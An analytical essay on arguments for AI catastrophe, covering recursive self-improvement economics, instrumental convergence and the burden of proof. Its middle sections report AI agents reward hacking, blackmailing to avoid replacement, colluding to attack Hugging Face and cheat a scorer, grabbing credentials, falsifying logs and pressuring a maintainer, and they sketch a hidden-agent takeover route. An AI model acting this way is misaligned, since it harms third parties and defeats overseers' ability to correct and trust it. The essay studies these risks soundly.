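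The study gives no probability of extinction, and Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are useful to policymakers. Three people looking at three known threats could also miss a fourth, so their analysis can't put an upper limit on the risk. On the other hand, a scenario that violates no physical law may still be extremely unlikely. The main reasons for doubt are that it has no precedent and that many difficult steps would all have to succeed. Humanity's survival of past plagues and eruptions is only partly reassuring, because an AI, unlike a plague or an eruption, could deliberately search for survivors.

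RAND also set a stricter standard than the catastrophe argument requires. If AI systems permanently took control and a million people remained alive, that would count as survival in the study, but it would still be an AI catastrophe. The AI wouldn't need to reach every isolated village, though it would still need to gain control of physical systems and keep people from taking it back.

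## Rapid self-improvement and the economics of research

Even if superhuman AI is possible, it might develop slowly enough for people to find and correct mistakes along the way. Many arguments for catastrophe assume that it won't, because AI systems that do AI research will speed up their own improvement until progress is far faster than anything in the past. I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, writing that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

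Some versions of the claim are much stronger than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean something faster, in which years of advances take months or less. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

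### The growth condition

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and their research speed doubles whenever the software becomes twice as good. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much more research each doubling requires than the last. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much, it will take less time, because the systems now work twice as fast. If it requires 2.5 times as much, it will take longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

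| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 0.9 months | just under 4 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 89 months | 33 years |

Chan and colleagues describe the growth of software quality with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

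where A is software quality, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, they assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that the ratio r = λ/β has to be greater than 1. In the long run, each doubling of research effort doubles software quality r times. In the table, r is about 1.7 in the first row and 0.76 in the last. Good was too confident, because a machine can be more intelligent than its designers even if r is below 1.

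### Diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are shrewder and live deeper. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

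Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't solve this, because the problems themselves get harder. He is right, but the growth condition already allows for diminishing returns, so the outcome depends on how strong they are. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed rose eighteenfold over those 21 doublings, each took about 15% more research than the one before. In the table, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than 100% more research than the last. So if every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the amount of chip research, progress in chips would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns.

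This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the explosion claim. The semiconductor industry bought more equipment as well as hiring more people, and the extra researchers would have achieved less without the extra equipment. A software-only explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of computers.

### Replacing human researchers

As ideas become harder to find, progress usually continues only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and human researchers take decades to raise and train. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, has built models in which AI removes this limit, because a company with a program as good as a human researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have made a similar argument about the economy as a whole.

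Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model uses about half a million on research that would take a person up to a working day. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that future expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's models.

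Even with so many researchers, progress would slow down again if r were below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages of their results, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

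These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for r run from 0.73 to 2.1, from 0.38 to 2.7 and from 1.07 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers. Their data come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements help large models much more than small ones, so part of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may be due to bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers.

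### Bottlenecks

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can sometimes use very small experiments to predict how a large model will behave, but some ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones.

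Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. An AI might therefore become far better at programming but improve much less at work that is harder to check.

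Training a large model can take three months or more. In the first row of the table, every doubling from the sixth onwards takes less than three months. If each one required a new three-month training run, progress would stop accelerating there and continue at four doublings a year, which is still a sixteenfold annual improvement. Developers might avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can't head towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly approaches zero.

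An explosion would have to end when it reached physical limits, and it might end much sooner. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that implied the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it later slowed.

All this makes the most extreme versions of the claim, such as intelligence growing without limit within days, very improbable. It doesn't rule out a tenfold acceleration that lasts for a few years. Economics does not contradict that claim the way the conservation of energy contradicts perpetual motion, and Thorstad accepts that his objections do not make an explosion physically impossible. But economics is still relevant, because economists can state the condition that the claim has to meet, even though they can't yet tell whether AI research meets it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly notes that current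 tests of AI systems do not identify how much an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

Someone who gives an explosion a credence of one in a million must be almost certain that r is below 1 or that some bottleneck will hold, and the estimates don't justify that much confidence. Forecasters have given much higher figures for a milder acceleration. In a small 2025 study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, participants estimated the chance that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median of 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record.

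### Is AI research already accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how close AI research is to the threshold today, when humans still do much of the work. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

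They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

The middle term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold increase would be only about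 4% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still growing threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8% per point, below Anthropic's self-reported figure. On the other hand, the threshold is higher than 15% if research effort has recently been growing faster than threefold. It may have been, since OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to rise, so we can't tell from a past average whether future models will cross the threshold.

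Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction, but it isn't fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal messages and other records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

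The 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster research has become. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the real effect could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it. An OpenAI chart described in Willison (2026) has the same problem. It shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, but not how much OpenAI got for the money.

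AI has produced impressive results on some research problems. In an Anthropic experiment, nine AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety research task, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. But the task had a score that the agents could try to raise, and Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note a common view that AI agents are only picking the low-hanging fruit. Early successes like this don't show that r is above 1, because most searches go well at the start.

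Overall AI progress has sped up, but this is weak evidence for a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the best scores on the index began to rise almost twice as fast. That was before AI agents did much research, and it roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's estimates include a later acceleration, but its size depends heavily on the assumed starting point. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

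Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, and it does not claim that Claude's help has doubled that pace. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, so Redwood doubts the staff survey that reported the gain. Anthropic has also relied on staff opinion for safety decisions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had judged the research abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly by asking 16 employees.

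Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. That so many experts take an explosion seriously is some evidence that the idea isn't absurd, though Pachocki and Clark work for companies trying to automate AI research. The paper's statement about the threshold, however, cites Cunningham and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence. A better test would be for a company to randomly assign its researchers to an older or a newer model and compare how much research they complete.

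## Misaligned goals and loss of control: mechanism and precedent

A superhuman AI that improved itself quickly need not threaten human control if it did what people wanted. The argument for an AI catastrophe therefore also needs a claim about what AI systems will try to do. We can break this claim into four links:

- An AI system acquires aims that its developers did not intend.
- It pursues those aims against its instructions.
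- It gains resources or avoids correction.
- People cannot stop it.

Here, an aim is any result that a system's behaviour keeps working towards, whether or not the system has anything like human desires. A system is misaligned if it has aims its developers did not intend.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith also claims that by 2070 people will be able to afford to build sufficiently powerful systems and will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive.

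### How a system acquires the wrong aims

Developers often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score, or reward, only approximates what they want, so a system can score well without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game that kept hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Thorstad describes another program, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, that learned to put a bucket over its head.

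A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. In one experiment, a program learned to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key was a good way to open more chests. When researchers moved the program to a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Aiming to collect keys and aiming to open chests had led to much the same behaviour during training, so the developers could not have told from the program's success which aim it had learned.

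The mechanism for unintended aims is therefore well known, and researchers have observed it many times. Thorstad accepts this but points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to accept the disempowerment of humanity for the sake of something else. Thorstad says that no known case of wrong generalisation comes close to this, and that many involve very simple programs.

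He also asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do during days of unsupervised work, because a model can state a rule correctly and still break it. Some of OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, the month after Thorstad's paper.

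### Steps that serve many aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably try to survive, keep its aims, improve itself and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any aim. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is the main reason people give for expecting a system with a harmless-sounding aim to resist correction.

Thorstad thinks the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity conflates claims of very different strength. Money would help most people get what they want, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and very few want to rule the world. Likewise, power might be useful to most AI systems, but they might not seek it, or might not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

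Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. They define the power of a state s roughly as how much reward an agent could expect to collect from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V* is the most total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

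Turner and colleagues compare states by shuffling the rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with 99 places where it could stay. It cares only about where it ends up, and values each of the 100 outcomes differently. If we shuffle those values at random, staying on is best in 99% of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, moves that keep more options open are at least as likely to be best, under most such shuffles, as moves that keep fewer open. They conjecture that agents will therefore tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they also prove that seeking power isn't always best. In one of their examples, a move to a state with power 2/3 is more likely to be best than a move to a state with power 3/4.

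Thorstad raises three objections:

1. **Harm.** A tendency to avoid shutdown is not a tendency to disempower humanity. An agent could also keep its options open in order to help people.
2. **Dreamland.** Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a closed network of 1,000 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. In the example above, about 91% of shuffles would now send the agent there for good. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, this trick would solve the problem. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.
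3. **Shuffling.** Nobody chooses an agent's values by shuffling them. A man who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he nearly became one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random and asks what we could then predict. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards preserving desires, because they think a rational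 agent need not keep its goals.

So the theorems give little support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably disempower humanity. They don't show that it would be safe either. Training might favour useful aims, but it might also favour persistence and getting around obstacles if these raise the score. Gallow concludes that we need careful empirical work more than armchair speculation.

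### What AI agents have done

Some of that work used simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a made-up company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, but the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

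In July 2026, an OpenAI test of whether several models could break into pieces of software had real consequences. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own using software tools, and OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. They were mainly looking for information about the program that scored the test, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

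The incident provides evidence about each link. The agents pursued an unintended aim, which was to get a passing score by any means. They did so against instructions, and in many cases they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but continued when another agent gave it permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

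Agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Some stopped working on their tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to all the agents, as instrumental convergence would predict. They experimented with falsifying records of their actions, which could have made correction harder. But Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood Research, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their target was the automatic scorer. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to discover the activity and begin shutting down the runs.

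METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they say these systems are often unreliable. They didn't examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training, which OpenAI traces back to May, or most of what happened after 13 July.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented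 people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had not told any agent to deceive anyone, but it can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed another case in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. California sued OpenAI over its testing the same month. Inc. Russia reports that the suit mentions at least 80 incidents and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety.

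People may also blame AI for unrelated failures. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority suffered outages in November, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

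### Warning shots or ordinary accidents?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about misaligned AI, described it in November as one of several significant losses of control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that a more capable group of agents with similar aims might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. On this view, agents have now shown outside the laboratory that they will break rules, cooperate and acquire access in pursuit of aims nobody gave them, and more capable agents will do the same things better.

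WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, attributes the incident instead to a human failure to control the agents. Many of the conditions do look correctable. Developers can remove impossible tasks or reward agents for giving up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

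OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses for customers. When it later added the usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some tests. It also says its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own safeguards, and METR's investigation did not cover them. AISI had likewise left internet access on and the developers' filters off. Some of its tasks wrongly suggested that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

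Both readings can be right, just as a burst boiler shows both that steam can break iron and that the owner should have fitted a better valve. The risk of catastrophe depends on whether safeguards keep up as models improve. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American, called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and said that what had changed was the models' capability. If so, the set-up was adequate for earlier models and failed because nobody strengthened it in time. A hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour per run would also leave the total unchanged if companies ran a hundred times as many agents with the same tendencies.

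Fixes can introduce new faults. OpenAI suspects that the agent with the email scripts behaved as it did because of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. To tell the two readings apart, researchers could track how often agents break rules per run as models become more capable and safeguards improve. Counting reported incidents isn't enough, because the count also depends on how many agents are running and how hard people look. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones.

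None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. That is some comfort, but agents capable of such attacks have existed only briefly, so there have been few relevant trials.

### How much the incidents should change a credence

Let L be the claim that capable agents acquire unintended aims and pursue them against instructions. Let M be the claim that such agents go on to gain resources, avoid correction and become impossible to stop. This route to catastrophe requires both. Suppose that an incident has a likelihood ratio of λ for L, and that it affects our credence in M only through L. If p is the prior of L, then

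P(L and M | incident) = P(M | L) × pλ / (pλ + 1 − p)

The fraction can't exceed 1, so the result can't exceed P(M | L), however convincing the incident is. The table uses an invented figure of 3% for P(M | L) and gives the credence in L and M together.

| Likelihood ratio for L | Prior of L is 1% | Prior of L is 40% | Prior of L is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.03% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
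| 10 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Seeing agents break rules in pursuit of unintended aims could raise someone's credence in catastrophe fiftyfold if they had thought such behaviour almost impossible, but should barely change it if they had already expected it. In the middle column, an incident with a likelihood ratio of 100 for L has a ratio of only about 2.5 for L and M together, because the incident is just as probable if people go on stopping misbehaving agents as it is if they don't.

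The July incident should also raise P(M | L) somewhat, because the agents gained control of some of OpenAI's own computers and had about eleven days between setting up their main message board and the alert that exposed them. People eventually stopped them, but this is weaker evidence about a superhuman system, because we would expect people to be able to stop today's agents whether or not they could stop a far more capable one.

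The incident also made people more careful. OpenAI paused some of its training and now requires monitoring in many tests that previously had none. If such changes halved P(M | L) to 1.5%, someone with a 40% prior for L would end up with a P(M) of about 1.5%, hardly above their initial 1.2%. If they instead decided that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and doubled P(M | L) to 6%, their P(M) would rise to about 5.9%. Two people can therefore agree about what happened in July and still disagree about whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

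People have proposed mechanisms for M too. In one scenario, agents secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company and disable the systems that would detect them. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, including the training of new models, and the hidden agents influence that training. By the time governments and armed forces depend on those models, the agents can seize control. This doesn't require exotic physics or a plan to kill everyone, but every step has to succeed while people are looking for signs of it, and nobody has observed an agent keep copies of itself running undetected in this way for long.

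Researchers could learn more about M by testing whether they can find and remove agents that are trying to stay hidden. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI pilot programme that might help. The programme gives outside groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of these groups, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage work or conceal what they do. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material.

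## Is AI catastrophe an extraordinary claim?

Some critics accept that AI agents have broken rules and that AI research may be speeding up. They object that a catastrophe is such an extraordinary outcome that evidence like this can't make it credible. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim.
2. Extraordinary claims have very low priors.
3. A claim with a very low prior remains improbable unless the evidence for it is extraordinary.
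4. The evidence for AI catastrophe is ordinary.
5. So credence in AI catastrophe should stay very low.

Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, directs a version of this at the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He lists three of their claims that most observers regard as extraordinary: that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or something comparably bad, that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude, and that AI and the world economy may grow extremely fast. He says it isn't enough to show that such claims are physically possible, that current evidence doesn't rule them out, or that a few considerations suggest them.

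He is right about physical possibility. An event can be possible but very unlikely, such as a retired trapeze artist becoming the next prime minister of Norway. If no law of physics forbids superhuman AI, we lose one reason for a very low prior without gaining a reason for a high one.

Thorstad illustrates the danger with two cases. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that people had reported more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940, and that at least a thousand were both hard to explain and suggestive of amazing abilities. He thought mistakes and hoaxes could explain only some of the reports, so he concluded that others were probably of real devices or organisms from secret groups, on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad finds no argument for dismissing mistakes as an explanation. A thousand reports are about 1% of the total, so mistakes could account for all of them if one mistaken sighting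 in a hundred produced a report that was hard to explain.

The other case is Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky relied largely on economics blogs, and felt vindicated when the bank loosened its policy in 2013 and the economy grew by about 2%. But Matthew Barnett, whom Thorstad cites, found no clear change in the growth trend after the new governor took over. If the economy would probably have grown about as fast anyway, the growth was only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, agreed that the new policy helped but thought "trillions" was too high.

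These cases show how people can become too confident in a startling claim, but neither is about AI. Thorstad ends by asking whether extraordinary evidence supports the claims about existential risk and rapid growth and, if not, why so many effective altruists give them substantial credence.

### Three meanings of "extraordinary"

If a claim is extraordinary only when a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts it, as Deming holds, then the second premise is true. But the first premise is then false, because no such evidence contradicts the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

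"Extraordinary" could instead mean that most observers find the claim startling. The first premise may then be true, but the second is doubtful, because surprise is usually weak evidence against a claim. Thorstad seems to move from this meaning to a stronger one. He first says that most observers regard the claims as extraordinary, and later says that extraordinary claims "are themselves unlikely".

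Finally, "extraordinary" could mean that a claim has a very low prior. The second premise is then true by definition, and the sceptic has to argue for the first. The table shows which grounds for a low prior apply to each part of the catastrophe argument.

| Claim | Conflict | Absent mechanism | Lack of precedent | Novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | no | partly: no proven design | partly: some fields only | no |
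| Rapid self-improvement | no | partly: strength of feedback unknown | yes: no sustained case | no |
| Unintended aims | no | no: training can produce them | no: seen repeatedly | yes |
| Lasting loss of control | no | partly: proposed steps untested | yes: people regained control | no |
| Extinction | no | partly: no complete route shown | yes: humans have survived | no |

Some stronger versions of these claims, such as the claim that an AI could predict every conversation years ahead, do conflict with accepted theory, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It also doesn't depend on every row of the table, since people could permanently lose control without dying out, and could lose it to systems that had improved slowly.

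Most of the remaining doubt is about lasting loss of control, because nobody has shown that all the steps leading to it would work. But nobody has shown how people would keep control of superhuman systems either, so the lack of a proven mechanism counts somewhat against both predictions.

### A low prior without a conflict

A sceptic can accept that AI catastrophe doesn't conflict with any theory and still defend a low prior. The claim that Fred had a rare genetic condition didn't conflict with biology either, but its prior was one in a million. AI catastrophe could have a low prior because it requires many uncertain steps, or because humanity has survived every threat so far.

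Our survival over 200,000 years is mainly evidence about natural dangers. A more relevant record would be past predictions that a new technology would destroy humanity. Suppose historians found 50 serious ones, none of which had come true. Laplace's rule would give the next one a probability of 1 in 52, or about 2%, which is low but far above one in a million. Some of those predictions, such as those about nuclear weapons, may also still come true, and anyone alive to check the record would find that none had so far. But if there is good reason to think such disasters might be impossible, the probability should be lower than Laplace's rule gives.

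Carlsmith worked through the uncertain steps in 2021. He gave each of his premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- By 2070, people can build sufficiently capable AI agents and can afford to: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive: 40%.
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
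- This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity: 40%.
- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities have a large effect on the result. If we raise each of the first five by 15%, so that 40% becomes 46%, the result doubles to about 10%. If we halve each of them, it falls to about 0.16%. To justify a tiny credence, a sceptic has to argue that the steps are improbable, not just that there are many of them. Six premises multiply to one in a million only if they average about 10% each.

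Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply probabilities like this tend to get answers that are too low, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which left a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. One case proves little, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the stages were clearly related, since a candidate who survives the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

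The same could be true of AI. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to control. Each of five steps has an 80% chance if it is very hard and a 20% chance if it is fairly easy. Every step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. But the correct answer is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, which is about 16%. Multiplication is still valid if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, as Carlsmith intended. But it is difficult to imagine a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and to judge the next step from there rather than from today.

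His list also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, for example after 2070. And it isn't obvious that we should list the steps to catastrophe rather than the steps to safety. If five things must go wrong for a catastrophe and each has a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 3%. If five things must go right to avoid one and each has an 80% chance, we avoid it only about 33% of the time, so the probability of catastrophe is about 67%. The two calculations can't both be right, so somebody who finds both lists plausible should recheck the individual probabilities and whether every item on each list is necessary.

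### Who has to prove it?

A reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* expresses a common view, that the burden of proof falls on people who predict a departure from history. The reader argued that they have to explain why the future will be different, because nobody has ever developed a superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. Another reader added that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong.

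Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject the popular rule that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the positive claim. We can restate any positive claim as a negative one. For example, "AI will take control" could describe the same event as "people will not stay in control." Pigliucci and Boudry think the burden depends on priors, which should come from background knowledge that both sides share, and ideally from the consensus of relevant experts. This works well for UFOs, because most astronomers consider visits by aliens exceedingly improbable, but less well for AI catastrophe, about which the experts disagree.

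Pigliucci and Boudry also distinguish this evidential burden from a prudential one, which depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Someone who picks up a gun should treat it as loaded until they have checked, even if it probably isn't. Likewise, a government might reasonably require safeguards against an AI catastrophe that it considers unlikely. But the severity of a disaster doesn't make it more probable, and a government that ignored probabilities would have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

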